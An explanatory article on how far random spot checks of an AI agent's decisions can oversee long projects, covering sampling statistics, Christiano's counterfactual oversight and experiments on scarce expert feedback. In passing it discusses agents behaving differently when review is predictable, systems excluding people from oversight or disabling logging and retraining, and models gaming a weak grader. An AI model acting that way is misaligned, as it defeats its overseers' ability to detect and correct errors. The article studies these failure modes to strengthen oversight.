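# Spot-checking AI agents on long projects: when a small sample of decisions gives real oversight

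## What it means to spot-check a long AI project

A spot check of an AI project is a review of a randomly chosen subset of the AI agent's decisions. Accountants sample invoices and factories sample parts because examining all of them costs too much. Sampling matters for AI agents because they have begun to take on projects that would take a person weeks or months, and they produce far more material than a supervisor can read. It's unclear how well the method works for these projects. Invoices usually have little to do with each other, but a late decision in a research or engineering project may make sense only to a reviewer who knows what the agent found or assumed months earlier.

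### Agents, logs and decisions

As a working definition, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. An agent's core is a large language model, the kind of system that powers chatbots. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, distinguishes the agent from its harness, the software around the model that runs the tools, stores notes and retries failed steps. The user states a goal, and the model makes a plan and carries it out, often changing the plan after an error or a surprise in the data. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, stresses that the user hands over discretion as well as labour, because the agent decides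 which procedure to follow.

The log is the stored record of the agent's messages, actions and tool results. Even small jobs produce long logs. Passi and Singh cite a test in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US presidents' birth cities are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log was 7,230 words long. Logs can also be hard to interpret. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) list what an overseer would have to follow: the model's written reasoning, the tools it picked and the inputs it gave them, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and its outputs. They argue that it can be impossible to recover the answer to even a simple question, such as why the agent chose a certain tool, and that an agent's own account of its behaviour can mislead.

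Most entries in a log aren't worth a supervisor's attention. A decision, as the term is used here, is a choice that the agent could have made differently and that affects the result. Opening a file hardly counts. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give two examples of choices that do count. One is changing the criterion by which a study evaluates its results, and the other is dropping incomplete records, which can change the population that an analysis describes. The person in charge may want to look at either choice, even if it is reasonable.

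Logs don't come with the decisions marked, so a person or program has to list them before anyone can draw a sample. This is hard. Sun and colleagues took real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had decided, and gave eight language models the record up to that objection. Even with a method that organised the record for them, no model scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures used for this test. A decision missing from the list can't be sampled, which limits how good a spot check can be.

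To judge a decision, a reviewer also needs to see the earlier decisions, findings and instructions that bear on it. Passi and Singh describe a case from a biology lab, where agents label moments in a video of a walking fly by whether a leg is on the ground or in the air. The data may pass between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooks this shifts every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, so a reviewer who sees only the labelling step, and not the files it used, has no reason to object.

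### How long agents work and how much they produce

The length of an agent's work can mean either the agent's own running time or the time a person would need for the same task, and the two can differ greatly. At the start of 2026, the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran for about 45 seconds. The longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026, according to Anthropic.

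The tasks are much longer when measured in human time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI capabilities, estimates a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which an agent succeeds half the time. In its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours, or about two working days, are unreliable with the present set of tasks. OpenAI's self-reported figures cover real research assignments. By October 2026 its agents finished 46% of tasks worth two to four hours of human work without intervention, and 35% of those worth four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Apparently finished assignments could still contain mistakes that took substantial human work to correct, so someone has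 to decide how much of the work to read.

The clearest example of the volume of work involved comes from mathematics. In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reported that the work took 11 days, ran "largely autonomously", and produced 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory whose members helped to build the platform for the run, put the proof at more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a swarm of agents did the work and used about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had a £1 million grant to run his own formalisation project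 over five years.

At one line a second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 450 days to read those 13 million lines. Nobody has to, because Lean checks the proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step as an unproved placeholder. Most long projects have no such checker. For instance, no program can certify that a forecast is based on the right patients.

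### An invented example: forecasting hospital beds

Suppose a hospital asks an agent to build a system that forecasts how many beds it will need. The work would take one person 1,000 hours, or about six months full-time. The agent might work much faster, but the months here follow the human schedule. The agent makes 2,000 consequential decisions. In the first month, it drops patient records with missing entries. In the fifth, it picks a forecasting model that makes sense only if dropping those records did. The supervisor can't carefully examine all 2,000 decisions, so she reviews 100 chosen at random. Her coverage, the share of all decisions that she reviews, is 5%.

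Whether the exclusion did harm depends on which records were incomplete. If the gaps fell more or less at random, the remaining patients resemble the whole and the forecast loses little accuracy. But if the gaps cluster among emergency admissions at night, when staff fill in forms late or never, the cleaned data understate surges in demand. A model built for smooth demand then fits the data well, and the hospital runs short of beds on its worst nights. In that case, dropping the records was a decisive error, meaning a single wrong decision that is enough to make the project's result wrong or harmful. A reviewer who samples the choice of model in month five can't see what is wrong with it unless she knows that records were dropped in month one and knows something about night admissions.

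If she avoids all this by looking only at the output, she may miss a flawed method. Passi and Singh describe a benchmark task in which an agent had to compare the walking speed of a group of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging over each fly and then over the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at near-average speed, so the answer fell within tolerance and the researchers at first believed the agent had succeeded. After the team reviewed the agent's steps, the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another batch of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

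The bed-forecasting case assumes that someone has already extracted the 2,000 decisions correctly from the log. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this can't be taken for granted in a real project.

### What the supervisor wants from the review

The hundred reviews could serve three different purposes, and doing well on one says little about the others.

She may want to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. If five of the hundred decisions turn out wrong, her best guess is an error rate of 5%, or about 100 wrong decisions in the project, counting minor and serious errors alike. That helps her decide whether to use the agent again and how much correction to plan for. Anthropic's study of agent use did something similar. It drew 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) at random from its customers' traffic, had Claude classify them, and found that only 0.8% appeared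 to be irreversible, like sending an email to a customer. But the researchers could see these calls only in isolation, and Anthropic says it could not reconstruct how they combined into longer sequences. So the sample estimates a rate across all the actions, with some uncertainty about Claude's labels, but can't show whether any particular project went wrong.

She may instead want to find the one error that matters. With a 5% sample, she has a one in twenty chance of drawing the decision to drop the records, and she would still have to recognise it as a mistake. Finding that 98 of the 100 decisions were sound would suggest a low error rate, but a decisive error could still be among the 1,900 decisions she never saw.

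Or the review may be meant to give the agent a reason, or a training signal, to behave well. If the agent's behaviour changes when it might be checked, the chance of being picked affects all 2,000 decisions, including those no one reads. If developers train the model on the reviewers' verdicts, better habits may carry over to later work. The review can help in either way even if the supervisor misses this particular error. However, a training signal that arrives after the hospital's system has gone live is too late to help the hospital.

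### Sampling, approval and alarms

Random sampling is one of several ways to ration a supervisor's attention, and it isn't currently the usual one. Claude Code asks the user to approve every action by default, and people tire of this. According to Anthropic, new users turn on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session the figure is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, which the company takes as a sign that they are still watching, but in a different way. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, pointing to "approval fatigue", in which people facing repeated prompts stop paying attention to what they approve. The interruption figures don't settle this, because they don't measure what users missed. Step-by-step approval also gets less practical as jobs get bigger. On Anthropic's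 public interface for developers, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Another approach is to call in a person only when something seems to warrant it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, would do this when the agent reaches a predefined type of action, when it asks for help, or when the coordinating software detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. All three triggers depend on a person or system anticipating where problems will occur. Dropping incomplete records might well trigger none of them, because the step is common in data work and adds little cost, and an agent that treats it as routine has no reason to ask for help.

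A random draw doesn't depend on that kind of foresight. It is as likely to pick the decision to drop the records as any other, and the agent can't tell in advance which decisions will be checked. But most of the decisions drawn will have been fine, and because the check comes afterward, it can't stop an irreversible action as an approval step can. A sensible hospital would combine these methods, for example by requiring approval before the system touches live patient data and sampling from the rest. The remaining question is how much the sampling contributes.

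There are broadly four views on whether checking a small sample of decisions gives real oversight. One is that it does if the reviewer checks each sampled decision very thoroughly. Another is that sampling can't work when a project's decisions build on each other, because the reviewer will probably miss the error that matters and may not recognise it if it is in her sample. Some would rather redo the project independently, or test the finished result as a whole, than read individual decisions. Others would restructure the work beforehand so that a reviewer can judge each piece on its own. Much of the disagreement is about three questions that evidence can help answer: how much context a reviewer needs to judge a decision, where in a long run the serious errors occur, and how agents and reviewers behave. The third question covers whether the prospect of an audit changes what an agent does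 and whether a reviewer is still paying attention on her hundredth decision.

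## The case for checking a few decisions thoroughly

People who favour spot checks rely on a basic result in statistics, that the precision of a random sample depends on how many items it contains and hardly at all on the size of the collection it comes from. If the hospital supervisor finds five errors in her sample of 100 decisions, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 2% to 11%, or roughly 40 to 220 wrong decisions out of 2,000. If the project had 20,000 decisions and she still reviewed 100, her coverage would drop from 5% to 0.5%, but her estimate of the error rate would be almost as precise.

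The usual measure of precision is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's error rate and the true one. For an error rate p and n checks, it is about √(p(1 − p)/n). The size of the project changes this only slightly. With 100 checks and an error rate of 5%, for example, the standard error is 2.12 percentage points for a project of 2,000 decisions and 2.17 for one of 20,000. So a supervisor doesn't need to review more decisions just because her agents take on longer projects. She does need four times as many checks to halve the standard error.

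Random sampling also works when each decision in a project builds on earlier ones. By the time the supervisor draws her sample, the agent has made all 2,000 decisions, and each is either right or wrong, so the only chance involved is in the draw. Even if one early mistake caused fifty later ones, a random sample still gives an estimate of the total that is right on average. Dependence does cause trouble when she has to judge whether a particular decision was wrong.

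### The rule of three

A sample with no errors in it still leaves room for some in the rest of the project, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a share p of the agent's decisions are wrong. Each randomly chosen decision is then sound with probability 1 − p, and the probability that n checks all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

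(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to fellow surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when many surgeons were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can claim a complication rate below 3%, but not that the procedure is free of complications.

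For the hospital supervisor, 100 clean checks put the error rate below 3% with 95% confidence, so up to 60 of the 2,000 decisions may still be wrong. (An exact calculation, which accounts for sampling without repeats from a limited pool, gives 57.) With 300 clean checks, the limit would be 1%, or 20 decisions. The 95% confidence level means that if more than 3% of the decisions were wrong, a sample of 100 would come back clean less than one time in twenty.

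The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in her sample. If she recognises only a share s of them, the upper limit on the error rate after n clean checks is about 3/(sn). A reviewer who catches half the errors she sees can rule out only rates above 6%, or 120 wrong decisions. In practice she won't know s, and for some kinds of error it may be close to zero. If she looks only briefly at the step that drops incomplete records, she will find nothing wrong with it, and checking a thousand similar steps just as briefly won't help.

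The main statistical reason for checking each sampled decision thoroughly is that doing a larger number of hasty checks can make up for a known share of missed errors, but not for errors that a hasty reviewer never sees. But if all errors were about equally hard to spot, and the supervisor had a fixed number of hours, she should double the time per decision only if that more than doubled the share of errors she caught in the decisions she checked.

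### Counterfactual oversight

So far the supervisor has used sampling only to measure the agent. A more ambitious argument is that a few careful judgments can improve all of the agent's decisions, including the ones nobody reads.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the name scalable oversight to the problem that arises when designers have a way to evaluate a system's behaviour, but it takes too many resources to use often. The system may then extrapolate badly from the few cases it has seen. The paper's example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray sweet wrappers but put stray phones aside. The people in the office could settle any doubtful case by saying whether they had lost something, but the robot can't keep asking them, so it has to learn the right behaviour from occasional answers.

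Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a co-author of that paper, has proposed a way to use the occasional answers. *Human in counterfactual loop* contrasts it with three familiar arrangements: a system that runs unsupervised, one that acts only on a person's instructions, and one that a person watches and can override. His alternative, counterfactual oversight, works as follows.

1. The agent comes to a decision. It predicts what its overseer would say if she considered the matter carefully, and acts on that prediction.
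2. A random draw, which the agent can't predict, determines whether the overseer will really review the decision. Christiano's example is a probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
3. If the draw picks the decision, the overseer receives the relevant context and takes as long as she needs. She may spend hours on something that the agent settled in seconds.
4. Her verdict becomes training data, and the agent's later predictions of her judgment improve.

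The name refers to the second step, in which the agent does what the overseer would have told it to do if someone had asked her, though usually nobody does. *Human in counterfactual loop* places the draw just before the agent acts, while a companion piece, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, places it afterwards. Either order works if the agent can't tell how the draw came out.

Much of the scheme's appeal is that it lets the agent work quickly while the overseer takes time to judge. An overseer who must approve every action has only seconds for each, but one who reviews a tiny fraction can study the circumstances of each decision. Christiano points out that a whole group could judge each one, even by democratic vote. At one review per 100,000 decisions, fifty projects the size of the hospital's would produce one review in total.

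Christiano gives two reasons not to cut the probability to zero. First, an overseer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what she is supposed to do, though one person can stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from thousands of machines. Second, the agent needs examples of her judgment to predict it well, and how many depends on what else it knows. Someone who has heard "please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need many examples of dropped boxes to know that dropping them is wrong, but a weaker system might need them.

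*Counterfactual Human Oversight*, the Future of Life Institute's summary of a $50,000 grant for this research, describes Christiano's plan as an intermediate approach. He wanted to avoid both an autonomous system with the wrong goal and human control of each decision, which becomes more limiting and expensive as AI improves.

### Why the draw must be unpredictable

Developers normally train a system on examples they have collected and labelled, then deploy it. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes two common problems with this. The examples go out of date as the world changes, and the system may learn a pattern that holds in the examples but not in real use. Suppose the developers of the hospital's agent had trained it on practice datasets in which records were incomplete more or less at random. Dropping those records would have been harmless every time, so reviewers would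 have approved. The habit would first do damage on real hospital data, where incomplete records are concentrated among night admissions.

If reviewers instead judge a random sample of the agent's real work, awkward datasets appear in the reviews at the same rate as in the work. The reviews also keep up with changes, because they continue as long as the agent is in use.

A random subset drawn in advance wouldn't be enough if the agent could find out which decisions were in it. Imagine that the supervisor always reviewed the first hundred decisions, or every decision about money. Training would correct the agent's mistakes in those cases and leave the others alone, so the agent could end up careful in one and careless in the other, without any intention to deceive. With an unpredictable draw, no feature of the situation distinguishes a decision that someone will review from one that nobody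 will, so the agent has nothing on which to base a difference in behaviour. If it cuts corners in 4% of all its decisions, then on average it cuts corners in 4% of the reviewed ones. Christiano calls this a formal guarantee that training data and real use can't noticeably differ, and concludes that a learner that behaves well on the first must behave well on the second. (The same unpredictability might also deter an agent that knows about the reviews, which is a separate argument.)

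The guarantee concerns how often the agent fails, and by the rule of three, 300 clean reviews only put that rate below 1%. An agent that does something terrible in one decision out of 100,000 will very probably pass all 300. The guarantee also depends on the overseer's judgment. Christiano says that if the agent predicts the overseer well, any failure comes either from a prediction error or from something that would also have gone wrong with her in charge. For example, a reviewer who sees nothing wrong with dropping incomplete records will train the agent to keep doing it.

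Counterfactual oversight also requires the system to cooperate. Christiano acknowledges that a flexible system trying to exclude people from the process would have many opportunities to do so, and that his scheme doesn't fundamentally change this. If one bad decision could disable the logging or stop the retraining, later reviews would come too late to correct it.

### When no single decision matters much

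Christiano sets this difficulty aside, which lets him state precisely when training on sampled decisions should be enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. The definition therefore excludes any case in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

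The formal version uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that any one decision can change the expected outcome, if the system behaves well in all the decisions that follow.
- k is the delay in learning, counted in decisions. What happens at one decision can influence the system's behaviour k decisions later.

The goal is a total result within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would achieve, where "aligned" means that the system makes the decisions people want and is about as capable. The O means "up to a constant factor", and ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. The total loss grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T, so the loss per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as the system keeps working and learning.

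Suppose an agent orders hospital supplies. A bad order costs at most £10, and the agent learns from each mistake after 100 more orders. If we leave out the constant, the bound after a million orders is £10 × 100 × 1,000, which is £1 million, or £1 an order. After 100 million orders it is £10 million, or 10p an order.

The argument for the bound is simplest when k = 1. Start with a run in which an aligned system makes every decision, and replace its decisions with the real agent's, one at a time, from first to last. The loss from each replacement is how much worse the agent's choice is than the aligned one at that point, assuming good behaviour afterwards. These losses add up to the entire gap between the aligned run and the agent's run. This turns a question about a long chain of decisions into a sum of separate losses, which the theory of online learning can bound.

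The bound holds even when decisions affect one another, because the value of each decision includes everything that follows from it. Dropping records in month one counts as a bad decision then because it harms the forecast in month six. But this makes decisions much harder to judge. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute these values exactly, since the best choice may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. He expects to settle for a weaker goal, such as making decisions that the overseer expects to turn out as well as the aligned system's.

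The mathematics is secure only for convex losses, whose graphs are shaped like a bowl, so that going downhill from any point leads to the bottom. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model slightly after each example. Mathematicians have proved that for convex losses it keeps the total excess loss within a multiple of √T. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so for them the argument is heuristic. Christiano is optimistic because if training can't find the best possible network, this handicaps the aligned system in the comparison as well as the real one. He adds that the experiments he knows of broadly fit the theory and that he would change his mind if others didn't. A smaller gap is that the standard results compare a learner with a fixed target, while here the aligned system used for comparison changes as the real one learns.

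Sampling fits into this framework because the argument requires only a training signal that is right on average. If reviewers judge a random share q of the decisions, developers can weight each verdict by 1/q to make up for the missing ones. This makes the signal noisier, and in the convex case with k = 1 the bound grows from a multiple of √T to a multiple of √(T/q), which is about 4.5 times as large at 5% coverage. Dividing by T gives a bound on the average loss per decision that is proportional to 1/√(qT), where qT is the number of reviews. As with error rates, the result depends on the number of thorough judgments and hardly at all on coverage.

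### Where the low-stakes argument stops

If ρ is large, the bound is useless. If dropping the incomplete records can ruin the whole forecast, ρ is about the value of the whole project, and ρk√T is larger than that value for any number of decisions. An agent could have an excellent average over 1,999 decisions and ruin the project with the remaining one. Training would eventually make that mistake rarer, but only after it had happened and a reviewer had recognised it.

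The bound is also of little use for a one-off project, even a low-stakes one. No system can lose more than ρ per decision, so a limit of ρk/√T is informative only if √T is larger than k. For the hospital's 2,000 decisions, √T is about 45. Unless a verdict changes the agent's behaviour within about 45 decisions, the bound is no better than assuming that every decision is as bad as possible. A supervisor who reviews the log after the project ends can help only with later projects. The argument therefore suits a company that runs the same agent on thousands of projects much better than a hospital that commissions a single project.

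Low stakes don't make a situation safe, either. Christiano describes a world in which any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand the pieces, AI systems could still do great harm there through many small steps that each passed review. Good judgments are still necessary, and he thinks the low-stakes setting isolates the problem of getting them.

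Most long projects probably contain both kinds of decision. If the hospital's agent chooses a slightly poor way to adjust for public holidays, the forecast gets slightly worse, and training on a sample of such choices should improve them over time. The same is not true of how it treats missing records. The supervisor can rely on the low-stakes argument only for low-stakes decisions, and she may not know in advance which those are.

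### Spending more on each judgment

The theory leaves open how many judgments an agent needs and what they would cost. Alignment researchers have sketched an answer in online discussion of how to train models on very long inputs. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings of a model's outputs as the reward. Paying people to read a million words or more from scratch for every rating would cost too much. But a model that has already learned from many ratings of short tasks might need only about 1,000 ratings of long ones. A $2 million budget would then allow $2,000 per rating, enough for perhaps ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time.

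In a larger effort, 100 skilled employees could make 1,000 judgments in 50 days, with each judgment taking one person five days. Developers could also combine these with hundreds of thousands of quick ratings by training one part of a model to predict the quick rating and another to predict how far the five-day judgment would differ from it. The figure of 1,000 rests on a guess about how well models generalise from short tasks to long ones, and the person who offered it doubted that anyone had yet done labelling this careful.

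If it's right, though, oversight of long projects becomes largely a matter of cost. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) explicitly treats scalable oversight this way, as the quantitative problem of making high-quality supervision cheaper. One of its examples is software security, where determining whether AI-written code contains a subtle weakness would be extremely expensive, especially if the weakness doesn't resemble known ones. The paper compares ways of dividing a fixed budget between cheap, unreliable labels and expensive, reliable ones. Earlier work on training strong models with weak supervisors hadn't tried spending part of the budget on fewer but better labels, and the paper finds that doing so is more effective under a range of realistic cost assumptions. For some budgets, a mixture of the two does substantially better than either alone.

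The ten-hour review makes sense only when developers can spread its benefits widely. If the hospital supervisor spent ten hours on each of her 100 decisions, the review would take 1,000 hours, as long as a person would need to do the project. But a developer could review one decision from each of 1,000 such projects. Each review would then take about 1% of the time a person would need to do that project, and every later project could benefit from the training.

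### An experiment with scarce expert feedback

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how well a limited number of expert judgments can train a model on two tasks without an objective answer. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for alignment research and wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment. Larger models stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each text they saw and scored it out of 100.

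Expert judgments are scarce in this set-up, so a second copy of the small model did most of the grading during training. But a model trained against a weak grader soon learns to get high scores from it in ways that an expert wouldn't approve of. The grader's scores keep rising while the expert's begin to fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Ye and Benton therefore trained in rounds. After each round, they collected new expert critiques of the model's latest work and used them to correct the grader before continuing.

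To measure success, they first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 judgments. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured what share of that gain each method using fewer expert judgments could recover. In the table, "fewer" means fewer expert judgments than direct training needed.

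| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| It received no correction | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| It followed a scoring guide based on expert critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Further training on expert critiques, smaller budget | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
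| Further training on expert critiques, larger budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

With scoring guides, Haiku did no better than it had with the uncorrected grader. Training the grader further worked well in both settings, which is good evidence that a model can learn a lot from a modest share of expert judgments.

The expert's written critiques were important in Ye and Benton's work on a story grader. When they gave the grader only the expert's scores, over-optimisation set in within 200 training steps in every round, even though they had used as many judgments as in the most expensive version. A grader that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that had both. For spot checks, these results favour a reviewer who explains what is wrong with a decision over one who only marks it right or wrong.

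In the same study, two targeted ways of choosing texts for expert review brought the grader no closer to the expert than random selection did. One chose the texts on which the grader's own repeated scores varied most, and the other chose those on which the grader and the expert disagreed most. The test was small, with about 100 texts to choose from, and it covered only the grader's prompt, so it doesn't show that targeted selection never helps.

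The results also support Christiano's advice to keep sampling from current work. When Ye and Benton retrained the story model from scratch, they recovered the full gain only with graders that had seen expert critiques of later stories as well as the untrained model's stories. Timing also mattered because over-optimisation was hard to reverse, which means that k in the low-stakes bound has to be small.

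The percentages warrant caution. The expert was an AI model, which Ye and Benton note simplifies the preferences of real experts. They studied only two tasks and ran each method once or twice, even though runs with identical data varied considerably. The method also used many judgments. Among the versions with further training, the one that used the fewest began with 3,000 expert judgments and added 1,500 in each later round. At $2,000 apiece, the first batch alone would cost $6 million, three times the whole budget in the earlier calculation.

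The expert in these experiments also needed to read only a text of about 1,000 words and the request or proposal behind it, which would take a person a few minutes. A reviewer who samples a decision from the fifth month of the hospital project has to catch up on four months of earlier work before she can write a useful critique.

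## The case that a sample cannot oversee a long project

A critic of spot checks can accept the statistics of error rates and still think the hospital supervisor is wasting her time, for three reasons. A small sample will probably miss a rare error. The reviewer may have to learn most of the project before she can judge any part of it. And a project can go wrong through a combination of decisions that each look fine.

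### Rare errors

Suppose a project contains N decisions, d of them wrong, and the supervisor draws n at random without repeats. She can draw C(N, n) different samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. A sample misses every error only if all n decisions come from the N − d sound ones, and there are C(N − d, n) samples like that. All samples are equally likely, so the chance that hers includes at least one error is

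1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

If only one decision is wrong, the formula reduces to n/N, which is her coverage. The table applies it to the hospital's 2,000 decisions.

| Wrong decisions among the 2,000 | Chance that 100 checks include at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1,900 |
| 2 | 10% | 1,553 |
| 5 | 23% | 901 |
| 10 | 40% | 517 |
| 50 | 93% | 115 |
| 100 | 99.5% | 58 |

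If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, 100 checks will almost certainly include a mistake. If it made only ten mistakes in the whole project, they probably won't. To have a 95% chance of drawing a single decisive error, the supervisor would have to review 1,900 of the 2,000 decisions. The size of the project barely affected her estimate of the error rate, but it greatly affects her chance of finding a single error. In a project of 20,000 decisions, 100 checks would include that error only one time in 200.

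Inspectors in other fields know this limit. The North American Plant Protection Organization warns in its guidance that sampling a shipment can never prove that a pest is absent.

Nuclear inspectors use almost the same formula as the one above. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, but it can't measure every container in a large store. Its safeguards glossary gives the number of containers to check as n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up, where β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion and D is the smallest number of containers someone would have to tamper with to get a given amount of material. For the hospital's project with ten errors and β = 5%, this gives 518 checks, one more than the exact answer. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the approximation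 never adds more than three checks in the cases that matter for safeguards.

The IAEA commonly plans for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance of selecting a tampered container. If one decision could ruin the hospital's project, the supervisor would need 400 checks for even a 20% chance of selecting it, four times as many as planned, and 1,800 for a 90% chance.

Inspectors also have an advantage she lacks, because they can calculate D. If a bomb's worth of material fills ten containers, a diverter has to tamper with at least ten, which makes him easier to catch. A decisive error, by definition, takes only one bad decision, so D = 1. The calculation also treats containers in a group as alike. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, list this among the method's limitations, since real items in a group differ. An agent's decisions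 surely differ more than containers of uranium powder do.

### Drawing an error and recognising it

The IAEA's detection probability combines the chance of selecting a defective item with the chance that the measurement identifies it as defective. If the hospital's project contains one decisive error and the supervisor would recognise it half the time, checking 100 of the 2,000 decisions gives her a detection probability of 5% × 50%, or 2.5%. Reading all 2,000 would raise it only to 50%, so she could not reach 95% assurance by checking more decisions.

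A recognition rate of one half is a guess, but there is some reason not to assume that reviewers do well. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people who oversaw a coding agent in a controlled study confidently missed silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault. A supervisor who confirms that the data-cleaning code runs and outputs the right columns is doing the same thing.

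She also can't tell from the agent's error rate how much review she needs. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

These calculations may be too pessimistic because they assume that the supervisor can find the error only by drawing the decision in which the agent made it. An early mistake often leaves traces in later work. Suppose that 300 later decisions used the data from which the agent had dropped the incomplete records. Her sample would contain about 15 of them. If each gave her a 2% chance of noticing a problem with the data, she would have a 26% chance of finding it this way, compared with at most 5% from drawing the original decision. The dependence between decisions can therefore help a reviewer as well as hurt her, but to trace a problem back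 four months, she has to know what the agent did then.

### What it costs to learn the project

Suppose a reviewer needs K hours to learn the project and then j hours to judge each decision. Checking n decisions takes her K + nj hours. The illustrative figures below set j at 0.1 hours, or six minutes, and compare a project that takes 300 hours to learn with one that takes 10.

| | Hours if K = 300 | Hours if K = 10 |
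|---|---|---|
| Checking 100 decisions | 310 | 20 |
| Checking all 2,000 decisions | 500 | 210 |
| Redoing the project | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Sampling reduces the time spent reading decisions, at j per decision, but not K, the time needed to learn the project. If the project takes 10 hours to learn, reading 5% of the decisions instead of all of them cuts the supervisor's total time by about 90%. If it takes 300 hours, the reduction is 38%. A supervisor who has already spent 300 hours learning the project could read the remaining 1,900 decisions in another 190 hours, which would raise her chance of reading the one with the decisive error from 5% to 100%. It would be odd for her to stop at 100 decisions. She would probably learn much of the project by reading the decisions, so reading everything might take less than 500 hours.

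A high K is also a problem for the plan to train an agent on ten-hour reviews of single decisions from many projects. If the reviewer first needs 300 hours to learn the project, each review takes about 30% of the time a person would need to do the project, instead of 1%. Splitting a review among several people increases the total time, because each of them has to learn the project. Ten reviewers who judged ten decisions each would need 3,010 hours for work that one person could do in 310.

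People who favour sampling can reasonably question the model's assumption that all decisions draw on the same body of knowledge. Perhaps each decision needs only its own small piece of context. If every decision took three hours of separate background reading and six minutes of judgment, checking 100 would again take 310 hours. But checking all 2,000 would take 6,200 hours, far more than redoing the project, and sampling would be the only practical kind of review. Real projects must lie between these extremes. How much reviewers lose when they lack context is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between software with clear documentation and a data analysis whose assumptions nobody wrote down.

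### Budgets for understanding an action

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) treats the difficulty as mainly one of limited resources. He thinks the more central case is an agent that takes too many actions for people to investigate each one until they understand it, rather than an agent whose actions humans could never understand, as people often imagine. Overseers therefore have to set a budget for each action, and its size determines how subtle a problem they can find. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by an early, not hugely superhuman system would escape an overseer who could spend the entire project's budget on it, but very plausible that it would escape one with a practical budget.

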